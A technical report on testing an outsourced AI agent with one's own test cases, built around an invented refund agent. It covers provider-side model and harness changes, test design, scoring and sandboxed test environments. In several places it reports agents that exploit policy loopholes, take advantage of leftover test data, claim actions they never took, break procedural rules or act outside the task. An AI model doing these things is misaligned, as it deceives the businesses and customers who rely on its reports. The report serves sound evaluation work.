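# Testing an AI agent that someone else controls, using your own test cases

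## What can change in an agent you do not control

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and acting on other systems. Examples include a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests, and a customer-service system that looks up an order and refunds it. Many organisations rent an agent from an outside company instead of building one. That company, the provider, runs the agent and can change it at any time. The organisation that uses the agent in its own product or work is the integrator.

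The rest of this report uses one invented example. An online retailer of household goods has an outside company, the provider, handle its refund requests with an AI agent. When a customer writes in the shop's chat window, the agent looks up the order, applies the retailer's refund rules, and then pays the refund, declines it or passes the case to an employee. The rules allow a refund within 30 days of delivery, and an employee must approve any refund above $200. The retailer wrote those rules and owns the order and payment systems. The rest belongs to the provider, which rents its language model from a model developer, so a change can start with either company.

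The retailer can send the agent messages, read the replies, and find every order lookup and payment in its own logs. It cannot inspect the model's internals, the provider's hidden instructions or the private reasoning that the model produces before it acts. This black-box access is enough to run tests, but it doesn't show the retailer what the provider has changed. Results can go out of date even for auditors with much deeper access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and the way people use it keep changing.

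### The layers, and how much a version label fixes

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as "Agent = Model + Harness". The model is the trained network that generates text. The harness is the software around it: system prompt, tool definitions, memory handling and default settings. A third layer, the computers and programs that run the model, sits beneath both. A version label is the name or number a provider uses to identify what is running. Most labels that integrators see are names of models, so they fix the model fairly well but hardly fix the other two layers at all.

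Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine what the model is capable of. Each Claude model ID stands for one fixed snapshot, and an updated model gets a new ID, according to *Model IDs and versioning* in the documentation of Claude's developer, Anthropic. An alias points to whichever version the developer currently recommends, so the model behind it can change. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company moved its alias "chat-latest" to a new model on 7 October and again on 24 November; OpenAI recommends its named models for production work. An alias can also select different models on different services. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "opus" selects Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service and the older Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*.

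New model weights can change almost anything about the agent at once, including its wording, the length of its replies, the tools it chooses and the decisions it makes. The provider specifies the model, so the retailer learns of a change only if the provider reports it. An outsider also can't confirm by inspection that the version has stayed fixed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that users have no guarantee that the model behind a given API address stays the same, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 189 such addresses in a little over four months.

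The software and hardware that run a model can change while its model ID stays the same. They include the chips, the router that picks a machine for each request, the code that draws each next word from the model's probabilities, and the filters that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic acknowledges that these parts can change and names an infrastructure update as the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave differently. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that identical weights and inputs can give different outputs under different serving programs, and that in an agent one small difference can alter the next tool call and everything after it.

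*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made the company's models give worse answers in August and September 2025. One sent short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine rebalancing of traffic on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Another bug put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third, a compiler fault, could remove the most probable next word from consideration. Because the routing tended to keep a user on the same server, if the refund agent had run on Sonnet 4, one customer could have received poor answers for a whole conversation while the next customer noticed nothing.

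A bug fix can also change how an agent behaves. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released three days earlier. It did not change the models' names, but it recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. An agent using one of these models to assess photographs of broken crockery might have started deciding some refunds differently after the fix.

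The remaining layers belong to the harness, and harnesses change much faster than models. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied five open-source coding harnesses, which averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Those releases are numbered, but a hosted agent like the retailer's runs on the provider's machines, and the provider need not number its changes or show anyone the numbers unless a contract requires it.

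The system prompt is text that the harness places before every conversation. It sets the agent's role, its limits and the form of its answers. Changing it can be as easy as editing a sentence, and a model ID does not identify which system prompt is in use. The retailer might notice shorter replies or a new greeting, but would find it harder to notice that the agent now interprets "damaged on arrival" more strictly.

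Tool definitions list the actions open to the model, describe each one, and specify the information each call must include. The retailer owns the payment system, but the provider writes the description of it that the model reads. As Zhu and colleagues explain, one harness may repair or retry a malformed call that another rejects, so the same attempted refund can succeed or fail. The tools can also change during a conversation. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI has let developers who build on its Agents API replace all the tools in a running session. No model ID covers these definitions either, but the integrator can see their effects because its own systems receive the calls. For example, a field that used to hold the customer's reason may arrive empty, or every order lookup may start running twice.

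Memory handling matters because a model can take in only so much text at once. When a conversation outgrows that limit, the harness must drop old messages, summarise them, or store them and fetch them back. The same model may succeed while a key fact is still in the text it receives and fail after the harness has cut it. Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced the code changes in 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, and found that changes to memory handling and to the code that communicates with the model were most often associated with lower quality. The model ID won't reveal a change to memory handling, and short conversations will look normal. Late in a long conversation, however, the agent may ask again for an order number that the customer gave twenty minutes earlier.

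An agent's default settings, which apply when nobody chooses otherwise, can change between releases. On Anthropic's own API, the default model in Claude Code moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and then to Opus 5.5 over successive releases. Another default is reasoning effort, which affects more than thinking time. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains that it controls how many files the agent reads, which tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. The default is "high" on Opus 5 and "medium" on Opus 5.5, and Anthropic cautions that the same word does not stand for the same underlying value on different models. An integrator can therefore record the effort level correctly, but the same level may mean something different once the model changes. After a cut in effort, the retailer would probably notice quicker replies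 first. It might then find in its logs that the agent no longer looks up a customer's earlier refunds before paying a new one.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The best-documented example of harness changes going wrong comes from Claude Code. Complaints about its quality built up through March and April 2026. On 16 April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that some users suspected Anthropic of weakening the product to save money or computing power, while others thought people had simply grown used to something that once impressed them. Anthropic pointed to a lower default effort setting and denied that a shortage of computing power was the cause. A week later, Anthropic's fuller account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three separate changes.

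The earliest change came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog inside the product and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the new default. The company reversed the change on 7 April and called it the wrong tradeoff.

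On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles memory. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so the model can refer to its reasons for previous edits. To make repeated requests cheaper, Anthropic also caches recent input, but it clears the cache after a period of inactivity, so resuming an old session means processing the whole history again. To reduce this processing, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion happened again on every later turn. The agent had less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Each deletion also prevented the cached input from being reused, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Anthropic took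 more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change was one line that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April, alongside the release of Opus 4.7, a wordier model. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Combined with other prompt changes, it hurt code quality, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

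The timing of the three changes explains much of the confusion. Until 26 March, only the effort setting was in effect. The memory bug then ran alongside it for twelve days and alone for three more. None of the three was in effect for the next six days, and then the word limit began on the day Axios published its article. The changes also did not affect every user. Users who had chosen an effort level manually were not affected by the first, and those who never left a session idle for an hour were not affected by the second. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation", and that at first its staff could hardly distinguish the reports from ordinary complaints.

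Anthropic's own tests at first missed the problems with two of the three changes. The memory bug passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's staff. It appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one by hiding it in most command-line sessions. The word limit went through several weeks of testing without showing a regression (a change after which the agent does worse on something that matters). Engineers then removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* states that internal evaluations caught none of the three, but Anthropic's testing had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, which the company accepted in exchange for much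 shorter waits. As with the memory bug and the word limit, every concrete example of lost quality that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented in Qwen Code had passed the project's automated checks.

Users tried to measure the decline themselves, with mixed results. Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. That fits the causes Anthropic confirmed, but according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, Laurenzo dated the shallower reasoning to the start of the year, two months before the first of those causes. Other users shared benchmark scores that had fallen. The researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tasks, and that the differences were small where the tasks overlapped. An outsider who wants to compare March with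 April needs to run the same tests in both months.

None of the three changes affected the model API, which developers use to send requests directly to the model from their own harness. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes Anthropic's developer account as saying that the fault was in the harness and the models had not regressed. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, read the postmortem the same way. This explanation comes from the provider, and outsiders cannot inspect the systems behind it. If it is right, an integrator who tested Claude through the API every day that spring would have recorded steady results while its programmers got worse work from Claude Code. Zhu and colleagues distinguish tests of a model inside a shared harness from tests of a complete agent system. The retailer depends on a complete system, so it has to run its tests through the same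 interface that its customers use.

The retailer would also have less warning of a drop in quality than a programmer would. One user quoted by InfoQ said that people notice such a drop when they work with the agent directly, but that in an automated pipeline it can go unnoticed until three tasks later. A refund agent is more like the pipeline, because no employee reads most of its conversations and a customer who receives too large a refund has little reason to complain.

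### Whether it changed, and whether that matters

An integrator such as the retailer needs to know whether the agent has changed at all, and whether it has changed in a way that matters to the integrator. To answer the first question, the retailer compares the agent's outputs from before and after some date and checks whether they still follow the same pattern, without judging which outputs are better. Statisticians and engineers call this change detection. To answer the second question, the retailer must first state what it wants from the agent.

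A change in the agent doesn't always matter to the business that uses it. If the provider shortens the agent's replies and every refund decision stays the same, the retailer may not care. If the agent starts to pay refunds 35 days after delivery, the retailer loses money, even if only a few words of the transcript differ. Some changes also affect some customers more than others. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested the 35 releases of Qwen Code on 50 bug-fixing tasks, using the same model throughout. They found no significant improvement in the share of tasks solved, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, the fragments of text by which model companies charge. That is a regression for an integrator that pays by the token, while one on a flat fee may notice only a longer wait.

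A provider cannot answer the second question for the integrator. Anthropic knew how its effort change affected quality and speed and thought the trade-off was worthwhile, but its users told it otherwise. The retailer's provider has many customers, and most of them might accept a few more wrong refunds in return for faster replies.

Each question also misses things that the other catches. A sensitive comparison will flag harmless rewording. A test that scores only the final decision won't detect that the agent has stopped checking earlier refunds until somebody exploits the gap. If the agent has paid out on day 35 ever since the retailer switched it on, no before-and-after comparison will reveal that.

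## Writing test cases that show the behaviour you depend on

To judge whether a change matters, the retailer has to write down what it wants from the agent in a form it can check. It can do this with a test battery, a fixed collection of test cases that each have a starting situation, a request and a scoring rule. A run is one attempt by the agent at one case, and a trace is the record of the run that the retailer can see (messages, tool calls, changes to its own systems). Some companies already rely on such collections. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Kimberly Bloomston of the software company 6sense says the company's tests turn a change of model "from a leap of faith into a regression test".

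### Finding the cases

The retailer's complaints file is a good place to start. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, prioritising those that affect users most. If the agent once refunded the same order twice, or counted the 30 days from dispatch instead of delivery, each mistake becomes a test case. That number suits an agent early in development, when each change tends to have a large effect, and mature agents may need larger or harder sets. The retailer's agent is already in use, so 50 cases would reveal a large drop in performance but could miss a small one. The retailer also needs ordinary requests from its chat records, with the personal details replaced, because testing only old mistakes would leave out most of the agent's daily work.

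Each written rule gives you at least two more cases, one on either side of its limit. For the refund window, these are a parcel that arrived 30 days ago and one that arrived 31 days ago. For the approval rule, they are refunds of $200 and $200.01. Writing such cases often exposes gaps in the rules, such as whether the $200 limit applies to one item or to the whole order.

The retailer can close some gaps by rewriting a rule, but others will stay open. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) contains 40 return requests built around vague clauses in Amazon's public returns policy, such as the condition that an item be "unused". Two people who listed the acceptable outcomes for ten of the requests disagreed substantially. Four language models also disagreed, and each was more consistent with itself than with the others. Anthropic's standard for a good case is that two experts would independently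 reach the same verdict, so requests like these can't be pass-or-fail cases. The retailer can still use them to detect changes by recording the agent's decisions without marking them right or wrong. If each model tends to apply a vague clause in its own way, a shift from mostly paying a refund to mostly refusing it on the same request suggests that something behind the agent has changed.

Finally, the retailer should list what the agent must never do, such as paying a refund to a card that the customer didn't use for the purchase, or revealing another customer's address. Each item needs a test case in which the customer asks the agent to do it.

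### Three cases for the refund agent

| | Ordinary refund | Refusal | Referral to an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting state** | A test customer has one order, a $45 kettle that arrived 12 days before the run. The order has no earlier refund. | A test customer has one order, a $60 lamp that arrived 41 days before the run. The order has no earlier refund. | A test customer has one order, a $260 coffee machine that arrived 9 days before the run. The order has no earlier refund. |
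| **Request** | The customer gives the order number, says the kettle doesn't suit the kitchen and asks for the money back. | The customer gives the order number, admits that more than a month has passed, explains that a long trip caused the delay and asks for a refund. | The customer gives the order number, asks for a full refund and suggests two payments of $130 if the total is a problem. |
| **Scoring rule** | Pass if the payment system shows exactly one refund, of $45, to the original card, and the reply confirms it. Otherwise fail. | Pass if the payment system shows no refund and the reply clearly declines. A referral to an employee fails, because the rules don't call for one. | Pass if the payment system shows no refund, the employees' queue holds one new entry with the right order and amount, and the reply explains that a person will decide. Otherwise fail. |

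Each delivery date is set as a number of days before the test run. If the kettle had a fixed delivery date, the order would fall outside the refund window within weeks, and a correct refusal would look as if the agent had changed.

The third case tests a referral and also a forbidden action, splitting the refund into $130 payments that each fall below the limit. The retailer should first add a rule that payments for one order count together. Without that rule, an agent that splits the refund is using a loophole, and people could argue about whether it failed. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test in this way, by using a gap in the policy to get the customer a better result.

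All three scoring rules are based mainly on what happened in the retailer's systems, regardless of how the agent got there. Anthropic found that tests that require a fixed sequence of tool calls break too easily, because agents often find valid routes the designers did not foresee. An employee should also work through each case by hand and score the result. If a correct solution fails, the case needs fixing. The next section covers whether a program, a model or a person should do the scoring.

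### Difficulty

A battery of sound cases can still miss most changes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) selects tasks that agents pass between 30% and 70% of the time, drawing on item response theory, the statistics of exam questions. In a simple version of the theory, the information one attempt gives about ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of passing the task. That is 0.25 at 50%, but only about 0.02 at 98%. Under the same model, a loss of ability that lowers a 50% case to 38% would lower a 98% case only to about 97%. The paper calculates pass rates across many agents, but the retailer has only one, so it would use the share of repeated runs that pass.

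Moderately difficult cases usually combine several complications. For example, an order may have come in two parcels, one inside the refund window and one outside it, and the customer may correct the order number halfway through the conversation.

Anthropic, by contrast, recommends that regression tests pass nearly 100% of the time. The two recommendations suit different purposes. The retailer wants to know if the agent pays $260 without approval even once, so that case belongs in the battery however reliably the agent passes it. Harder cases are better at showing a gradual decline.

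### Both answers, and the prime-number test of 2023

Anthropic also advises testing situations that call for an action and situations that don't. Its tests for web search in its chat product included questions that needed a search and questions the model could answer from memory. Testing only the first kind could have led to a model that searched for almost everything.

A well-known study of hosted models shows how test cases can mislead when they all have the same correct answer. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They first asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the same versions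 on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The critique concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the study gave no evidence of lost capability.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still dropped, from 84.0% to 51.1%, but the choice of numbers explains much of that gap too. They drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Answering "prime" unless the last digit ruled it out would therefore score about 84%. The critique's test set excluded numbers with factors below 30 to prevent this kind of shortcut. The 84.0% score doesn't prove that the March version used such a shortcut. Chen and colleagues checked eight of its worked answers and judged the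 logic mostly sound, but according to the critique, the model listed the divisors to try without trying them. When told to think step by step, the model certainly wrote less, averaging 638 characters in the March version and four in the June version.

Even with a balanced set of test cases, the retailer should count valid refunds, refusals and referrals separately, because the total can stay the same when the agent's behaviour changes. On the original primes and the critique's composites together, both versions would have scored about half, even though most of the answers had flipped. Similarly, an agent that went from paying every refund request to refusing every one would keep the same total on an evenly balanced battery.

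The study's programming test had a different fault. It combined format and correctness in one score. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers to 50 easy problems to the automatic judge of LeetCode, a practice site. The judge accepted 52% of the March version's answers but only 10% of the June version's, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the June version solved 70%, against 52% for March. One objection in the critique was that the test penalised the model for trying to be helpful. Chen and colleagues replied in their revised paper that they had asked for code only, and that stray marks can break software that uses the answers directly. Both points are fair, and separate scores would have shown each effect. The retailer can likewise check separately whether the right amount moved and whether the refund reason arrived in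 a form its database accepts.

### Coverage of tools and paths

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines several measures of how much of an agent's behaviour a battery exercises. One of these, tool coverage, is the number of different tools the agent used during the tests divided by the number available to it. If the retailer's systems offer the agent eight functions and it uses six during the tests, coverage is 75%. The retailer can calculate this for its own functions, but not for any tools inside the provider's systems.

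A path is the sequence of actions and tool calls in one run. Nobody can list all the possible paths, but Bhardwaj estimates their number with a formula from ecology, where it serves to estimate how many species a survey has missed:

estimated paths = *d* + *f*₁² / (2 *f*₂)

Here *d* is the number of different paths seen, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. If the battery produces 18 different paths, six of them once and three twice, the estimate is 18 + 36/6 = 24, so the battery has covered about three-quarters of the paths. If many paths turn up only once, many more probably remain unseen.

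### Related requests that deserve the same treatment

Sometimes the retailer doesn't know the right answer to a request but knows that two requests should get the same answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains a method for such cases, metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. The rule for how the output should respond is called a metamorphic relation. For example, squaring a number and squaring its negative must give the same result.

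*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies the idea to agents by comparing the final state of the systems they act on, so an agent may word its replies differently as long as it issues the same refund. Gupta varied 20 tasks with synonyms, other date formats, reordered facts, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Agents based on the model Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original requests and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with the stronger variations.

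The retailer could send its kettle request once politely and once angrily, or write "twelve days ago" in one version and the date in another. Tone may well affect the outcome. Borkakoty and colleagues gave the same return requests to simulated customers with different personalities, and the extraverted and neurotic customers got more favourable results than the agreeable ones.

An agent that refunds everybody would satisfy every relation of this kind, so the test set also needs pairs that should have different outcomes, such as the same request made on day 30 and on day 31. Agents vary from run to run, so a single mismatch is weak evidence. Bhardwaj proposes comparing how often each version of the agent breaks the relation.

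### Testing the battery with deliberate changes

In mutation testing, software engineers check their tests by deliberately putting faults into a program and counting how many the tests detect. The retailer can't alter the provider's agent, but it can build a simple refund agent from a rented model, its own instructions and a test copy of its order system. It then makes one change at a time, such as deleting the $200 rule, changing 30 days to 35, removing the tool that looks up earlier refunds, swapping the model or cutting off the start of long conversations. After each change, it runs the battery and compares the results with those from the unaltered version.

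Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, carried out such a check on ten systems in which several agents share the work. They made 1,084 altered versions and used 29,601 runs to compare test suites. The best of three suites that imitated common practice, a developer's quick checks, caught 72% of the changes that affected which agents and tools did the work. The suites did worse on changes that led an agent to use a forbidden tool:

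| Suite | Share of these permission violations caught |
|---|---|
| Developer's quick checks | 56% |
| One or two ordinary tasks for each agent | 50% |
| A random tenth of the possible tests | 40% |

Deleted restrictions were the hardest changes to detect, and the tests caught only 19% to 28% of them. Kahani and Bagherzadeh explain that an agent seldom takes a forbidden action unprompted, even once the restriction is gone. In their airline customer service system, they allowed the agent that answers general questions to change seat bookings as well, but it did so only on some runs. A fourth suite, with a test for every agent, tool, handover and prohibition, caught everything, but only because its tests also determined which changes counted as detectable. The other three suites were deliberately simple, so the exact percentages may not apply to a real company's tests. Real tests probably do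 share the weakness with prohibitions, which is why the customer suggests two payments of $130.

The retailer needs a rule for when a change counts as caught, since results differ a little even between runs of the same agent. Kahani and Bhagherzadeh ran each test three times and required at least two of the runs to differ from the original. Bhardwaj also accepts a statistically significant drop in the pass rate, or a shift in the pattern of tool use. Changes that have no effect should not count. If the retailer makes 20 changes, finds that two do nothing and catches 12 of the other 18, the battery's score is 67%, and the retailer can use the six misses to decide which cases to write next. It can also make a few harmless changes, such as substituting a synonym in the instructions, to check whether the battery raises false alarms. The score applies to the retailer's stand-in agent, and the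 provider's agent may react differently to the same change.

### When the test case is wrong

Specialists write faulty cases too. In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks that uses hidden tests to score a model's code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer study. A review pipeline that combined AI agents with a researcher's final judgement flagged 200 tasks as broken, and human reviewers, with five engineers on each task, flagged 249. Some hidden tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked so little that incomplete work passed. Some instructions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. In one task the instructions showed one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden test required two. OpenAI estimated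 that about 30% of the tasks were broken and stopped recommending the set. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks by then, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

Tests of written rules, which are closer to the retailer's, have similar faults. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public collections. In one set of tax questions, the form required taxpayers to enter zero when a result was negative, but the program that produced the answer key skipped that step. Correcting it changed 27 of 300 answers. One scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. Repairing it raised three models' acceptance rates by more than 80 percentage points each. In an office task, the agent had to report the cost of some equipment and whether the budget would cover it. The scorer checked only the cost, so it gave full marks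 to replies that were wrong about the budget. A refund case would have the same fault if it checked that no money had moved but ignored a reply promising payment.

Some of these faults do little harm when you are comparing two versions. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) gives scores on simulated retail conversations with and without the faulty cases. Leaving those cases out raised one agent's score from 60.5% to 63.8% and another's from 51.8% to 55.6%, so the gap between them only shrank from 8.7 to 8.2 percentage points. Faults are more dangerous when they affect one version more than the other, as the formatting marks did with GPT-4's code.

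Reading traces is the usual way to find such faults. Anthropic warns that a case is usually broken if a capable model fails it on every one of many runs. The retailer should keep its traces so that it can regrade old runs after correcting a scoring rule. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business data, had a fraud task whose answer key named 249 courier accounts to remove. The platform had already deactivated 138 of them, so agents lost marks for sensibly leaving them out. *Argo-Bench* cut the key to the 111 active accounts and regraded every run.

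### Keeping the battery useful

A case that has passed on every run for months costs money and reveals little about gradual change. Unless it guards against a forbidden action, the retailer can retire it or run it only after a known update. How the remaining cases are chosen affects how well they represent the full set. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) tried to estimate a working agent's pass rate on its full test suite from 50 cases, about a tenth of the total. Random selection was off by 4.4 percentage points on average. A statistical method that allowed for several kinds of ability was off by 2.8, but one that placed every case on a single scale of difficulty was off by 6.5.

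The retailer's own rules will also change. If it shortens the refund window to 14 days, the correct answers to some test cases will reverse. It must update those cases the same day, or the resulting failures will look like a change in the agent.

The retailer should also hold back some cases that it never discusses with the provider. When it reports a failure, the provider may adjust the agent until that case passes without fixing the underlying problem. If the reported cases improve but held-back cases on the same rule do not, the repair was probably too narrow.

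Holding cases back doesn't keep them secret, because each run sends the request to the provider. *TRUCE* (2024) uses the term indirect leakage for test data that reaches a model's developer through ordinary use of a service whose terms allow training on what users send. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) looked for such leaks in published research. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), about 42% of the papers *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* reviewed had exposed test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly 4.7 million samples in all.

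Leaked material still turns up in new models. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a model named ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one problem from HumanEval, a public programming test, and then went on to reproduce the next problems in order. Copies of HumanEval are all over the internet, so a private refund battery runs a smaller risk. If it did leak, though, the agent could keep passing from memory while its decisions for real customers got worse. (An agent that recognises a test without having seen it before is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

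The survey repeats the advice not to run tests on a closed service that can't exclude them from training. The retailer can ask for this exclusion in its contract, but it can't inspect the training data. It can also replace the names, products and order numbers in part of the battery every few months, keeping each order the same distance from the 30-day and $200 limits. The rest should stay word for word the same, because new wording can change how hard a case is.

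## Running the agent and scoring what it did

If the retailer ran its test cases on its real systems, the agent would send $45 to someone's card every time it passed the kettle case. The retailer needs a safe place for the agent to act, a record of what the agent did there, and a grader, which is the program, AI model or person that scores each run.

### Building the test environment

The retailer starts by copying its order system, its payment system and the employees' queue. The copies run the same code as the originals but contain only invented customers and orders, and the copied payment system records refunds without sending them to a bank. The invented names and order histories should look ordinary, partly because an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test.

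The tests should use the live agent, because a separate test version might receive the provider's updates early, late or not at all. The test customer writes in the ordinary chat window, and a small program in front of the retailer's systems sends calls from test conversations to copies of those systems and all other calls to the originals. The program should sort calls by conversation rather than by order number, because a test customer may ask for another customer's address, and that lookup must not reach real data. This works only if each call carries a conversation number, which the retailer may have to request from the provider.

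The test also needs a simulated customer to answer the agent's questions. A fixed script is enough for short cases. An AI model can improvise in longer ones, but it makes mistakes of its own. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents in which a model plays the customer. The simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never acted, and some of these runs passed by accident. The retailer should keep the customer's model and instructions fixed, or a change in the customer will look like a change in the agent.

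After each run, the retailer restores the copies to their starting state. If yesterday's kettle refund is still in the database, a correct agent will decline today's request. Leftover data can also help an agent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier runs. The retailer can't erase anything the provider's harness stores about a customer, so it is safer to create a new test account with the same order history for every run.

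Finally, the retailer logs what crosses the boundary it owns. For each conversation it stores:

- every tool call it receives, with the time, the function, the details supplied and the response it sent back
- every record that changed, with the values before and after
- every network request that its own systems send as a result, such as an email to the customer or an instruction to the payment company

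Together with the chat messages, these make up the trace. The retailer will need the same traces later to compare versions. The logged events don't depend on the agent's own account of its work, but they don't cover what happens on the provider's machines. If the agent copies a customer's address from those machines to another service, the retailer will see only the original lookup.

### Simulated tools, vendors' test environments and live accounts

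There are alternatives to copying all of the retailer's systems. Parts of those systems may belong to other companies. The payment company, for example, may offer a test environment that accepts made-up card numbers.

| | Realism | Safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI model that plays the tools** | Replies look right, but the records behind them are often wrong | No real effects | Little to build, with a charge for every call |
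| **Coded copy** | High if the copy behaves like the original, including its errors | No real effects | A lot of engineering, and more whenever the original changes |
| **Vendor's test environment** | Real interface, though limits and delays may differ from the live service | No real money, but the vendor receives the test data | Little to build; the vendor decides when it is available and how it resets |
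| **Restricted live account** | Highest | Real money moves, up to a cap | Staff must buy, reverse and reconcile real orders |

Having an AI model simulate the tools takes little work, but the model may update the records incorrectly. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a tool's code and the current records, then asked for the tool's reply and the resulting changes. The models were right at least 99% of the time when nothing should change, but got the complete update right in only 10% to 23% of cases when an action did change records. Where three or more details should have changed, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in at least half of the cases in which they got the records wrong, so an agent reading the reply would not notice the error. The models answered without extended reasoning, and newer ones may do better. But such errors would matter in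 the retailer's test, because a refund changes the payment record, the order's status and the count of earlier refunds together, and the scoring rules depend on those records.

Coded copies behave the same way every time, but *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) notes that they usually take extensive manual work, and tries to reduce it by converting real services into code automatically. A copy also needs checking against the original. *MCP-Persona* (2026) did this for 14 tools from the workplace app Lark, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures, and starting the real and simulated tools from the same state. Simulated tools that relied only on the documentation returned generic errors where the real service gave specific codes. This matters to the retailer because an agent may stop if it receives "refund already exists" but try again if it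 receives "request failed". The retailer could replay a few dozen recorded calls against its copy, then place a handful of real orders each month through a capped live account to catch whatever the copy gets wrong.

### Why the final answer is not enough

The scoring rules in the previous section check the records because an agent can tell the customer that it has paid a refund when the payment system shows none. But an agent can also behave badly and still leave correct records. Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and found that between 27% (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral-Large-3 on airline tasks) of the passing runs failed at least one of six further checks, such as whether the agent had invented a policy or claimed an action that it never took. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect scores on τ-bench's successor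 and found that 48 broke at least one procedural rule. Many such breaches do no immediate harm. For example, the kettle case would still pass if the agent skipped the lookup of earlier refunds.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, October 2026) looked for hidden conduct in coding agents. These agents run on the user's machine even when the model is hosted elsewhere, so an integrator can watch much more than the retailer can. AgentSpy starts each run in an isolated virtual machine and records, from outside, every program the agent starts, every file it opens and every host it contacts. These records are more detailed than the agent's own log. If the agent runs a script that uploads private keys, its log shows only the command that ran the script, while AgentSpy also records the key files and the destination.

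The researchers gave 77 tasks to OpenAI's Codex harness with three different models and ran each task three times. Every task came with guidance from specialists, which included instructions and often scripts. The researchers kept only the 88 pairings of task and model in which all three runs passed the automatic tests. These are sometimes counted as 88 tasks, although many tasks appear more than once. Two of the researchers read the reports independently and flagged 16 pairings for activity unrelated to the task and 15 for reaching the result without the supplied guidance. One such run out of three was enough to flag a pairing. The two readers agreed very closely (0.96 and 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, a measure explained below).

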